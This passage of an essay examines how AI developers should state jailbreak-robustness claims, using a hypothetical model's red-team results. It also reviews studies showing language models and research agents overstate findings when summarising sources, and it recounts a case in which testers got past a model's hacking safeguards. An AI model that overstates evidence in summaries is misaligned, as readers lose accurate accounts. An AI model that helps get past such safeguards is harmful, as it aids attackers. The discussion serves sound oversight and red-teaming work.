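Another of their conversations is less convincing. A patient asks how the clinician can be sure the prediction is right. The clinician replies that there are always risks, but that the machine only assists, that its predictions fit the clinician's own judgement, and that it will get this one right. Kaas and Habli think this is enough for someone without technical training. But the reply includes no error rate, and the patient could reasonably conclude that the machine is almost never wrong. The problem is that they consider the best exchange to be the one that most efficiently persuades the listener to accept a claim they assume is true and justified. A company releasing a model can't assume that, because its readers are trying to work out whether the evidence justifies the claim.

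### John's case against openness

In another paper, *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), John argues that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. He writes about climate science, but the argument is easy to apply to AI.

According to John, non-experts who accept a scientific claim assume that scientific institutions work well enough for scientists to assert only what meets their standards, and that a claim which meets those standards deserves belief. People often judge the institutions by a false picture of how science works, so they may reject a sound result once they see how scientists arrived at it. John's example is the 2009 leak of emails between climate scientists, including one about a "trick" to "hide the decline". Many people took the emails as proof of fraud, although Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of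 Trust and Distrust*, writes that they showed nothing like it on closer inspection.

The equivalent misconception in AI is that a secure system can't be broken. A customer who believes this and reads that 12 attacks on Alder succeeded may switch to a competitor that publishes no results and is far easier to attack.

John concludes that experts may sometimes "well-lead" an audience, that is, bring them to a true belief by hiding complications or giving a more precise figure than the evidence supports. Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, recounts John's example of a shepherd who sees one wolf attacking the flock but shouts that there is a pack, because the townsfolk wouldn't come out for one. They come, and they are right to believe that the sheep are in danger. But John forbids what he calls wishful speaking, in which a scientist makes a poorly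 supported claim for the practical benefits of having people believe it.

Figdor replies that the shepherd breaks the spirit of John's own rule, since he too treats other people's beliefs as a tool. Kelsall (2021), in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position as a form of paternalism. Moore makes the more practical objection that well-leading works only while the audience doesn't know about it, so a shepherd can't announce a policy of exaggerating wolves. The method also requires an audience that already trusts the speaker, so it doesn't help with suspicious people, and it makes things worse if they find out.

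Moore adds that lay people rarely judge experts on their own. They rely on politicians, journalists or campaigners who have looked more closely, as many people affected by AIDS relied on the activist group ACT UP to scrutinise medical research. Someone who would misread a leaked email or a list of successful attacks can still benefit from its publication if a person they trust can interpret it correctly.

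These replies are stronger against a company than against climate scientists. John's argument needs readers to assume that the institution speaks only when its evidence is good enough, but a company selling a model has another obvious reason to speak. The company also knows little about the people it would be well-leading. *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025) points out that paternalists often lack the facts about people's circumstances they would need to do the job well. Alder's company may not know which customers serve Spanish speakers, and its test was only in English.

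John is still right that bad news can reduce trust. *Lying increases trust in science* also says that openness raises trust when the news is good and lowers it when the news is bad. It recommends correcting the public's idealised view of science instead of lying. For a robustness claim, the company can make the correction in one sentence by telling readers that by December 2025 British government testers had found universal jailbreaks for every model they had tried, so a few successful attacks don't make Alder unusually weak.

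John's argument about sincerity also has some merit. A spokesperson can properly report a consensus they privately doubt, because the audience is relying on the institution's standards, not one person's opinion. Likewise, an employee with a hunch that Alder is much stronger than the tests suggest should keep that hunch out of the announcement. If evidence supports the hunch, the company should change the base claim first.

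### One document for everyone

The company could avoid tailoring by publishing only the base claim. Then nobody could accuse it of telling regulators one thing and customers another, and anyone could check any detail.

But people who don't read the document will still hear a short version of it from a reporter or a salesperson, and the company will have done nothing to make that version accurate. Even with a single document, whoever writes the first page decides what most readers will learn.

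Desmond (2023), in *The ethics of expert communication*, argues more generally that "be transparent" is poor guidance, because every message emphasises some facts and leaves others out. A scientist advising on a health crisis could explain all the research to the public, including every assumption and uncertainty, or announce only which course of action is safe. The full explanation is hard to act on, while the short announcement hides the fact that some people are at much lower risk than others. The climate scientist James Hansen faced this conflict in 1988 when he told the US Congress that he was 99% confident that the greenhouse effect was causing a long-term warming trend. Other scientists criticised him for not conveying the uncertainty in the models, but Hansen thought he had described the research accurately.

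A document for everyone also can't include working attack methods, so it would never be quite complete. The proposal is still right that the base claim should be public and that anyone should be able to read it.

### Four tests for a short version

The arguments so far suggest four tests for an audience version:

1. It states no more confidence than the base claim.
2. It leaves out nothing that would change this reader's decision.
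3. Someone who has read it would not feel deceived on seeing another version.
4. The fuller version is within reach.

The first test combines Grice's rule against saying what you lack evidence for with John's ban on wishful speaking. It covers what a sentence implies as well as what it states. "Alder resists expert attack" fails because it turns a result from 20 experts in a test into a prediction about all experts, for which the company's evidence is weak.

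The second test applies Grice's rule of relevance to decisions: a writer should keep any fact that would change the reader's decision. The epidemiologist also fails this test, because listeners would have judged the vaccine differently if they had heard about the animal studies. Which facts to keep depends on the reader. A firm whose users all write in English can probably do without the warning that the company tested only English, but a firm with Spanish-speaking users needs it. A version for a mixed audience should keep anything that would change the decision of a sizeable part of that audience.

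The third test is to imagine a customer and a regulator swapping documents. The customer shouldn't mind that the regulator's copy is longer and more technical. But if the customer's copy mentions only the 600 hours and the regulator's copy reveals 12 successful attacks, the customer is in the same position as the students who learned what the buyer really planned. The test also rules out well-leading, which the swap would expose. Some people will feel deceived by any omission and others won't notice a serious one, so the writer has to picture a reasonable reader who understands both documents.

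The fourth test is there because no writer can foresee every reader's needs, and Moore's intermediaries need something to scrutinise. A link beside the claim satisfies the test if it leads straight to the base claim. But the link doesn't excuse a misleading sentence, because many readers will never follow it.

A company could pass the first test with the disclaimer "No AI system is completely secure, and results may vary," which overstates nothing. But the disclaimer is as true of Alder as of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which low-skill attackers broke at least 98% of the time in FAR.AI's tests. It fails the second test because a customer choosing between the two systems would learn nothing from it. Expert knowledge can also do harm if experts state it so hesitantly that other people's overstated claims displace it, according to *Communicating Uncertainty*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

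Each hedge should specify what is uncertain, so that readers can act on it. A customer who reads "We tested only in English" instead of "results may vary" knows to run a few tests in Spanish.

### What a company may withhold

The company doesn't have to publish the 12 prompts that got past Alder's safeguards, because they may still work and printing them would help attackers. It can also withhold trade secrets, such as the data it used to train the classifier.

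John's account of silence gives a workable limit. Silence is deceptive when the audience expects experts to speak up and so takes their silence as a sign that a claim is well established. For example, a senior epidemiologist deceives people if she stays out of a public debate knowing they will conclude from her silence that a vaccine is safe. Scientists who keep quiet about how to build a bomb don't deceive anyone.

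By this standard, the company can withhold the prompts but not the fact that they worked. It should tell readers what kind of information it has left out, why, and whether the published figures take account of it:

> We have not published the 12 successful prompts, because they may still work. The figures above include all 12. We also keep the classifier's training data private, for commercial reasons.

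The notice gives each reason for withholding information separately because passing off a trade secret as a security risk would be a lie. Saying "For security reasons, we do not discuss test results" would hide the successes. The company also could not honestly omit a second test with worse results, because readers will assume the published test is typical.

Withholding evidence, even when justified, gives readers less reason to believe the claim unless someone they trust has examined the evidence for them. An auditor or a government institute can read the prompts in confidence and confirm that the company has described them fairly. If one has done so, the notice should name that reviewer.

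### The back-translation check

People who write a short version are poor judges of it because they know the base claim and fill in the gaps without noticing. If they have misled readers with true statements, they will probably judge the result more kindly than those readers would.

Researchers who translate questionnaires often check the result by having a second translator, who hasn't seen the original, translate it back, and then looking for differences. A company can check the short version of a claim in a similar way. It gives the short version to someone who has seen nothing else and asks them to write down what it implies about how often attacks succeed, what the claim covers, and how certain it is. Someone else compares the answers with the base claim. The questions should be open, because a question like "Did the test cover other languages?" could lead the reader to suspect that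 it might not have.

Here are two versions of the Alder claim for a notice on the company's website. Every statement in the first is true:

> Twenty experts attacked Alder 2.1 for a total of 600 hours and found no universal jailbreak. More than 99% of our 3,000 test attacks failed.

The second is longer:

> In tests that ended in October 2026, Alder 2.1 with its safeguards on gave prohibited hacking help in 12 of 3,000 attempts (0.4%). At that rate, someone who tried 100 different requests would have about a one-in-three chance of getting some help. Twenty experts spent 30 hours each looking for one method that works on most requests and found none, though one may exist. We tested only hacking requests, in English, with known methods. We have not checked whether Alder behaves the same way in everyday use, and more patient or inventive attackers may do better. The full claim is available at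 the link.

A reader of each might answer like this:

| | Base claim | Reader of the first version | Reader of the second version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate | 0.4% of attempts, or about a one-in-three chance of at least one success across 100 different requests | "Attacks almost never work." | "About 4 in 1,000 tries work, so someone persistent could get something." |
| Scope | Hacking requests in English, known methods, classifier on | "Any kind of misuse." | "Hacking requests in English, using known tricks." |
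| Certainty | Strong for the counts, moderate for similar attackers in real use, weak for better attackers | "Experts have shown it can't be broken." | "The test numbers are solid, but real life could be different." |

The first version fails on every row. It leaves readers more confident than the base claim allows, leads them to believe that the test covered all misuse, and would give them good reason to feel deceived if they learned about the 12 successes. Adding "no system is perfectly secure" wouldn't help, because readers still wouldn't know about the successes or the test's narrow scope.

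The second version passes, although it also omits some details. The correction from 0.4% to 0.5% is unlikely to change what a visitor to the website does. All 12 successes came from nine of the 300 requests, which might matter to a security team worried about one particular kind of attack, so a version for that team should include this detail.

The comparison can also show that the writer hedged too much, as it would if a reader of a more timid version wrote "nobody knows whether the safeguards do anything".

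The readers should resemble the intended audience, since an engineer will supply knowledge that a customer lacks. A few correct readings can't prove that a version is clear. If five people all read it correctly, up to 45% of such readers might still misread it, by the same calculation that gave 14% for Alder's 20 experts. A single misreading is more useful, because the writer can ask that reader which words caused it.

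## How confidence changes as a claim is passed on

The back-translation check covers only the versions that a company writes itself. Once Alder's announcement is public, a reporter may shorten it, a salesperson may quote the reporter, and a customer may ask a chatbot to summarise what the salesperson sent. Each of them usually works from the previous version, and few will open the base claim. A checker who compares one of these later versions with the base claim should look for seven changes:

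| Change | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The scope disappears | In tests of hacking requests in English, Alder 2.1 gave prohibited help in 0.4% of attempts. | Alder gives prohibited help 0.4% of the time. |
| "None found" becomes "none exist" | Twenty experts spent 30 hours each looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. | Alder has no universal jailbreak. |
| A rate per attempt becomes a rate per user | About 1 attempt in 250 succeeded. | Only 1 attacker in 250 gets past Alder's safeguards. |
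| "Better than before" becomes "strong" | Alder 2.1 resists jailbreaks better than Alder 2.0 did. | Alder 2.1 has strong protection against jailbreaks. |
| "Tested by" becomes "approved by" | Twenty hired experts tested Alder 2.1 before its release. | Twenty experts approved Alder 2.1 for release. |
| An old result becomes a current one | In tests that ended in October 2026, 12 of 3,000 attempts succeeded. | A 2028 brochure: "Attacks on Alder succeed 0.4% of the time." |
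| A narrow failure becomes a total one | Twelve of 3,000 attempts got hacking help, on 9 of the 300 requests. | Hackers have broken Alder's safeguards. |

The change from attempts to users makes the risk look much smaller. If 1,000 attackers each tried 100 different requests, about 330 would get some help at Alder's test rate, but the sentence about 1 attacker in 250 implies that only four would.

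"Better than before" is a weak claim if the earlier model was easy to break. A model could exceed GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% refusal rate and still help with a third of the requests in the same test. It is also wrong to say a model was "approved by" its testers, because testers often have no say in the release and some may oppose it.

An old result is hard to spot because the number is still correct and only the date is missing. Alder's base claim expires in April 2027, so a checker who finds the 0.4% in a document written after that should ask whether anyone has repeated the test.

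The last change in the table can lead a regulator to act on a fault that affects nine requests, but people may not correct it because it sounds cautious. People in the dispute over Fable 5 also disagreed about how much a single jailbreak proves.

The economist Charles Manski has described similar habits in policy analysis. One of them, as summarised by the National Academies, is "wishful extrapolation", or using untenable assumptions to stretch a conclusion in the direction the analyst wants. His example is predicting how a drug will do in clinical practice from limited studies. Someone who quotes Alder's test rate as its rate in everyday use is doing the same thing.

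### Engineers, managers and the certainty trough

Confidence in a claim can grow before the claim leaves the organisation. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official inquiry into the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster, compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA flew 135 missions before retiring the shuttle in 2011, and lost two. At the engineers' figure, NASA would expect one or two losses in that many flights, while at the managers' figure the chance of two or more would be about one in a million.

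One argument for the managers' number, made in a NASA document, was that the shuttle's probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people. Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Earlier rockets gave little support to either reading, since 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel flights had failed. Feynman thought special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

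Officials also treated past success as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, in one case a third of the way to the seal's center. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when it was cut all the way to the center, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight.

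NASA changed its definition of failure for the space shuttle's main engines. The US aviation regulator counts a crack in a turbine blade as a failure. After inspectors found cracks in many of the shuttle's blades, NASA began counting only complete fractures in its reviews, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Counting only universal jailbreaks would similarly reduce Alder's failures from 12 to none.

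Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to assure the government of success and so keep their funding, or that they may have sincerely believed it, which would mean they were hardly talking to their own engineers.

In *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) described a more general pattern that includes the second explanation. The people who make a technology are often unsure of it because they know about the shortcuts and the awkward test results. People committed to the technology but distant from its development, such as programme managers, see only the finished figures and are the most certain. Outsiders who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology are also uncertain. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology's development therefore has a dip in the middle, called the certainty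 trough.

The idea has held up only in part. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, presents the graph as a schematic summary of several studies, so it has no measured scale. Lahsen (2005), who interviewed and observed climate modellers, reported that a model's makers are hard to separate from its users because several groups build the parts. She also found that modellers sometimes noticed faults in their own models less readily than some users did.

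The estimates for the shuttle's main engines show the same difficulty. An independent engineer who advised NASA put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, and NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines, said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers said 1 in 100,000. The managers were the most certain, as MacKenzie would predict. But Rocketdyne's engineers, who were closest to the engine, gave a chance of failure about 30 times lower than NASA's engineers did.

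This applies to AI developers only by analogy. The shuttle is a single case, which people study because it ended in disaster. AI systems also face attackers who change their methods to get past safeguards, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting rocket parts. And the engineers who train a classifier may know less about its weaknesses than outsiders who have spent weeks attacking it, so asking the people closest to the system isn't enough.

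A developer can still copy Feynman's method of asking people separately and comparing their numbers. Before an announcement, Alder's company could ask a tester, a classifier engineer and a product manager to write down separately the chance that an expert would find a universal jailbreak in 30 hours. If the tester writes 10% and the manager writes 0.1%, they should find out why before either approves the announcement.

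### Press releases and the news that follows

Much of the exaggeration in science news is already in the press release. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) studied 462 releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They compared each release, and 668 related news stories, with the original journal article. They looked for advice that was more direct than the article's, correlations restated as causes, and results from animals or cells restated as results about people.

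| Exaggeration, compared with the article | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation restated as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell result restated as human | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration themselves, but far less often than they repeated exaggeration from the press release. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggerated news, because a researcher who exaggerates a result to the press office may also exaggerate it to reporters.

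Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage. For example, 59% of releases with exaggerated advice led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the data are also consistent with an advantage of about 20 percentage points, so citing the study as proof that exaggeration doesn't increase coverage would overstate what it found.

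Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested whether more careful press releases lead to more careful news (*Claims of causality in health news*). Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication, and they randomly assigned each to one of four groups. For one group, they suggested headlines and main claims that matched the evidence, using "may increase" or "is associated with" for correlations. For another, they added a sentence about whether the study could show cause and effect. A third group got both changes, and the control group got only an irrelevant change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink".

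The effects on the 2,257 news items that followed were small. Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had set out to correct the release's claims, and 52% of the time otherwise. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. Careful releases were as likely to make the news as the others, at 55% in both groups.

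The trial was a weak test, because many press offices were already careful. Of the 144 releases in the two groups due to have their claims corrected, 55 needed no correction and 30 made no causal claim. The researchers suggested changes to the other 59, and the press offices accepted them for 35. So the two sides of the comparison differed much less than planned. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that causal overstatement in releases had fallen since the 2014 study, though that study may not have been the reason.

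Adams and colleagues also compared the releases by their published content, regardless of assigned group, and found a much larger difference. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a careful release and 32% of the time after a careless one. Stories included a caveat about cause and effect 20% of the time if the release did, and never if it didn't. These figures are less reliable than the randomised ones because careful releases may also have differed from careless ones in topic or in the reporters they attracted.

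None of these releases came from an AI company, so they are an imperfect analogy for an AI developer's announcements. A university press office usually writes about a peer-reviewed paper and has nothing to sell, whereas an AI developer runs the tests, writes the system card and the announcement, and sells the product. The developer has more reason to exaggerate, although reporters may also trust it less. Even so, a checker who finds an overstated news story about Alder should compare the company's announcement with its base claim before blaming the reporter.

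### When an AI model writes the summary

Many readers now get summaries of research from a chatbot. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without numbers or words like "many", used the present tense for a past result, or recommended an action. A model would produce a generalised conclusion if it shortened "Alder gave no prohibited help in 2,988 of 3,000 attempts" to "Alder gives no prohibited help", which is false because Alder gave prohibited help in the other 12 attempts.

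Summaries from six of the 10 models contained generalised conclusions significantly more often than the original abstracts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B had the worst results, on a set of 100 medical abstracts. Only 20 of the abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, but up to 93 of the summaries did. The increase for these three models ranged from 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries from Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

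Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the 600 article summaries, which came from versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with medical experts' summaries of the same articles. The models' summaries generalised more often, with an odds ratio of 4.85 (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The odds are the share of summaries that generalise divided by the share that don't, so this doesn't mean that the models generalised 4.85 times as often. If 30% of the experts' summaries generalised, about 68% of the models' would, a little more than twice the experts' share.

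The phrase "nearly five times more likely" is already in the paper's abstract, and the finding changed further as others retold it. Scimex's press notice, *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, makes the comparison with humans appear to rest on all 4,900 summaries. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeats this and adds Llama, which was not in the human comparison. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Generative AI routinely blows up science findings*, models "like ChatGPT and DeepSeek" draw inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. The 73% figure is for LLaMA 3.3 70B with one particular prompt, and it measures how often conclusions were broader than the source's, though such conclusions may still be true.

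These retellings are direct evidence that claims about AI test results can lose their scope, and that a narrow failure can be retold as a general one. Three examples can't show how often this happens.

Models from 2026 still change how certain a text sounds, sometimes raising its certainty and sometimes lowering it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, gave models single sentences reporting scientific findings. Five models, mostly small ones, changed the certainty of 38 to 64% of the sentences when asked to paraphrase them, and 44 to 75% when asked to rewrite them as newspaper reports. Three of the five raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and the other two were roughly balanced. Among larger models rewriting for a newspaper, Claude Opus 4.7 raised certainty in 32% of the sentences and lowered it in 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%.

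Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% were more certain than the original after one round and 40% after five. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. When told to preserve certainty, the models raised and lowered it about equally often, but they still changed it in about 40% of the sentences. These figures come from an AI judge. Human raters agreed with each other only weakly about which of two sentences was more certain, though the judge matched their average better than a typical rater did.

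The evidence closest to AI safety claims comes from *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), because many of its examples concern machine learning. The researchers checked systems that search the web and write reports with citations for "smoothing", defined as drawing conclusions more decisive than the cited sources support. An AI judge found material smoothing in about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions, about half of Claude Opus 5.5's, and 85 to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's. These rates may be too high, since a human rater agreed with only 62% of the judge's findings of material smoothing.

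They also describe a pattern that isn't in the table of seven changes, in which an agent combines several sound results into a conclusion that nobody has tested. If Alder's refusal training stopped 90% of attacks in one test and its classifier stopped 90% in another, an agent might write that together they stop 99%. That would be true only if the two failed independently, and an attack that fools one may well fool the other.

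Agents often never see the qualifications they leave out. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the pages it cited, and GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19%. For the rest, they relied on search results. Luna's typical search excerpt was 585 characters, long enough for most of Alder's website notice but only about a third of its base claim. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the agents the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5 and from 29% to 12% for Luna. Neither change alone worked nearly as well. A company can't control what an agent opens, but it can put the scope in the same sentence as the result, so that any excerpt that includes the result also includes its scope.

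Machine-learning abstracts have also come to hedge less. According to *SciZoom* (2026), a collection of research papers for testing AI summaries, hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The rate of assertive words such as "prove" stayed about the same. The drop is consistent with AI editing removing caution, but changes in the field's topics and habits could also explain it.

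### What readers make of the words

Even when a sentence is passed on word for word, readers can take a different level of confidence from it than its writer intended. The UN climate panel has tried to prevent this by giving its probability words fixed meanings, such as more than 90% for "very likely" and less than 10% for "very unlikely". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that tested whether the public reads the words this way. Respondents read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. The survey drew almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages.

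In every sample, people's estimates were much closer to 50% than the panel intended. A separate study, *Lost in translation*, found that Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the panel's definitions than British readers' were.

Survey participants were randomly assigned to read either the panel's usual wording, with its table of definitions, or sentences with the numerical range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Participants who saw the range in the sentence gave estimates that matched the panel's meaning more often and varied less, and they distinguished better between the terms. The improvement appeared in all the survey's languages.

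Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. Ranges built from American readers' answers matched about 40% of Australian and British readers' estimates, compared with 26% for the panel's own ranges. Even the better definitions failed to match most estimates, so a company shouldn't expect a glossary to solve the problem.

For a safety claim, this misreading hurts the company, because a customer who reads that a successful attack on Alder is "very unlikely" will probably imagine a higher rate than the writer meant. The phrase is also too vague to be much use, since it covers both 0.4% and 9%.

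These results probably apply to AI better than the press-release studies do, because they concern everyday words and come from a randomised comparison in many languages. However, all the sentences were about climate change, and AI companies often use words such as "robust" and "significantly safer" that have no agreed range. An attack rate also needs a unit, because readers can't tell from "very unlikely (0.4%)" whether the figure is per attempt or per attacker. Alder's website notice gives both.

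Many safety claims contain no probability word. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people how widely they thought 18 research findings applied, on a five-point scale. When a finding was a plain present-tense statement, such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", lay readers rated it about a third of a point broader than psychologists did and half a point broader than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated such statements broader still. An engineer who writes "Alder resists jailbreaks" may therefore mean "in our tests" and not realise how much more broadly customers will read it. A company that runs its back-translation check with a chatbot instead of human readers may also get broader readings than its customers would give.

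Across all groups combined, readers rated findings about a third of a point less broad when they were written in the past tense, and very slightly more credible. "Alder 2.1 withstood 2,988 of 3,000 attempts" is therefore safer to publish than "Alder 2.1 withstands attack", and a checker can easily see if a later version has changed to the present tense.

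## The Fable 5 jailbreak claim and how different readers took it

In June 2026, the claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 changed in several of these ways within three weeks. During that time, the US government forced the model off the market over a jailbreak that Anthropic called narrow.

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards meant to block hacking work. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards normally block. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this on 11 June during a call about something else with White House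 officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The claim from 9 June to 30 June

Anthropic published the claim in the system card and in a launch post on the same day, repeated it on 12 June in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and again when the model returned. The trade press reported it at launch, for example in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5*. The phrase "universal jailbreak" appeared in every version, but most of the text around it did not.

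| Date | Document | Wording on universal jailbreaks | Wording on the UK AI Security Institute's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | System card | The public contest had not produced "a single universal jailbreak" | The institute's own account, with its successes and failures |
| 9 June | Launch post | None in over 1,000 hours of the contest, and none by outside organisations "on long-form agentic tasks so far" | The institute had "made progress towards one" in a short test |
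| Launch week | SecurityWeek | None in over 1,000 hours of the contest, and no "critical bypasses" by outside testers | No mention |
| 12 June | Anthropic's statement | "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak" | The institute's name in a list of testers, without its result |
| 30 June | Anthropic's redeployment post | None "discovered at the time of writing" | No mention |

In an agentic task, the model takes a series of actions with software tools, such as scanning a computer, writing an attack and running it, instead of answering one question. The launch post's claim covered only long agentic tasks. That limit was important because the institute had already done better on single questions.

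### Whether the UK institute had found one

Two weeks after the shutdown, CNAS pointed out that, according to the system card, the UK institute had built a jailbreak for single questions and extended it to agentic work. Anthropic seems to deny this in its statement of 12 June, but whether it does depends on what "universal" means.

In the card, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks". The institute's jailbreak got Fable 5 to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In longer tasks it sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but the institute wrote that it could not yet reliably get a complete attack. By the card's definition, the institute had probably not found a universal jailbreak, so the statement was probably true.

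Anthropic used two other definitions that month. A footnote to the launch post defined a universal jailbreak as anything that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The statement of 12 June defined it as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". A wide range is less than most or all, so this definition is looser and the claim that nobody has found one is stronger. A method that gets answers about both finding and exploiting flaws might qualify. CNAS's own definition is even looser, requiring only that the same added text draws out prohibited answers to many different requests. The institute's published account never calls its method universal. It also doesn't give the number of questions the method worked on, so outsiders can't tell whether it met either of these definitions.

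The omission is a bigger problem than the definition. The launch post included the limit to long agentic tasks and the institute's progress, but Anthropic's statement three days later left out both. The statement lists the institute only among the organisations that spent "thousands of hours in total" attacking the safeguards. Anyone who read only the statement would reasonably conclude that the institute had tried and made no progress. The omission has the effect of a palter, but Anthropic may not have intended it. Anthropic had published the institute's findings itself, and it wrote the statement within hours of receiving the government's order.

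CNAS made the opposite mistake by leaving out the word "sometimes" and the institute's admission that it couldn't reliably complete long tasks. CNAS's readers could easily believe that the institute had gotten Fable 5 to carry out whole cyberattacks.

Another sentence in the statement is harder to reconcile with the card. Anthropic wrote that nobody had disclosed to it "a concerning non-universal potential jailbreak that led to a harmful result". Yet the card describes how Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a method it had developed against earlier safeguards, then got past Fable 5's safeguards and exploited a flaw in the Firefox web browser. Neither document explains the difference. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the launch, or it may have discounted this one because the testers attacked Opus 4.8 behind Fable 5's safeguards and so never reached Mythos-level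 skills.

### What the trade press changed

SecurityWeek's phrase "critical bypasses" replaced a technical limit with a judgement of importance. A working attack on Firefox sounds critical to most people, and so does the institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak. Neither contradicts what Anthropic wrote at launch, but both seem to conflict with SecurityWeek's sentence. SecurityWeek also left out the institute's progress.

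The claim about testing hours also changed within about a week. In the card, Anthropic wrote that it believed the public contest's roughly 100,000 attempts corresponded to "on the order of 1,000 hours". The launch post gave the figure as "over 1,000 hours". After the shutdown, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop described 1,000 hours of testing by internal and external teams, which had found no universal jailbreak that would open up Mythos for "cyber and biology work". But the original estimate covered only the public contest, whose tasks were all about hacking, so it didn't include other testers' work or any testing on biology.

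Some accounts of what alarmed the government also mentioned biology. In an interview by Sy and Hudgins that PBS broadcast on 16 June, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter said officials feared that users could get past safeguards against "cyberattacks, bioweapons, and other bad things". Nothing that Anthropic or its outside reviewer has published about Amazon's report mentions biology. The officials may still have worried about it, since people who have seen one safeguard fail may doubt the others.

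### How serious Amazon's finding was

On 12 June Anthropic wrote that the method had turned up a small number of minor, already known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried to reproduce the results with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

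The most detailed independent reading comes from Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped create the Pentagon's first programme for paying people who find flaws in its systems. Anthropic gave her a copy of Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. In her view, Fable 5 did the ordinary finding, fixing and testing that anyone defending software needs, and she concludes that this "is not a guardrail bypass". She describes the resulting programs as tests of repairs, while Anthropic describes one of them as a demonstration of an exploit. A single program can be both, which is much of why it is hard to decide what a model should refuse.

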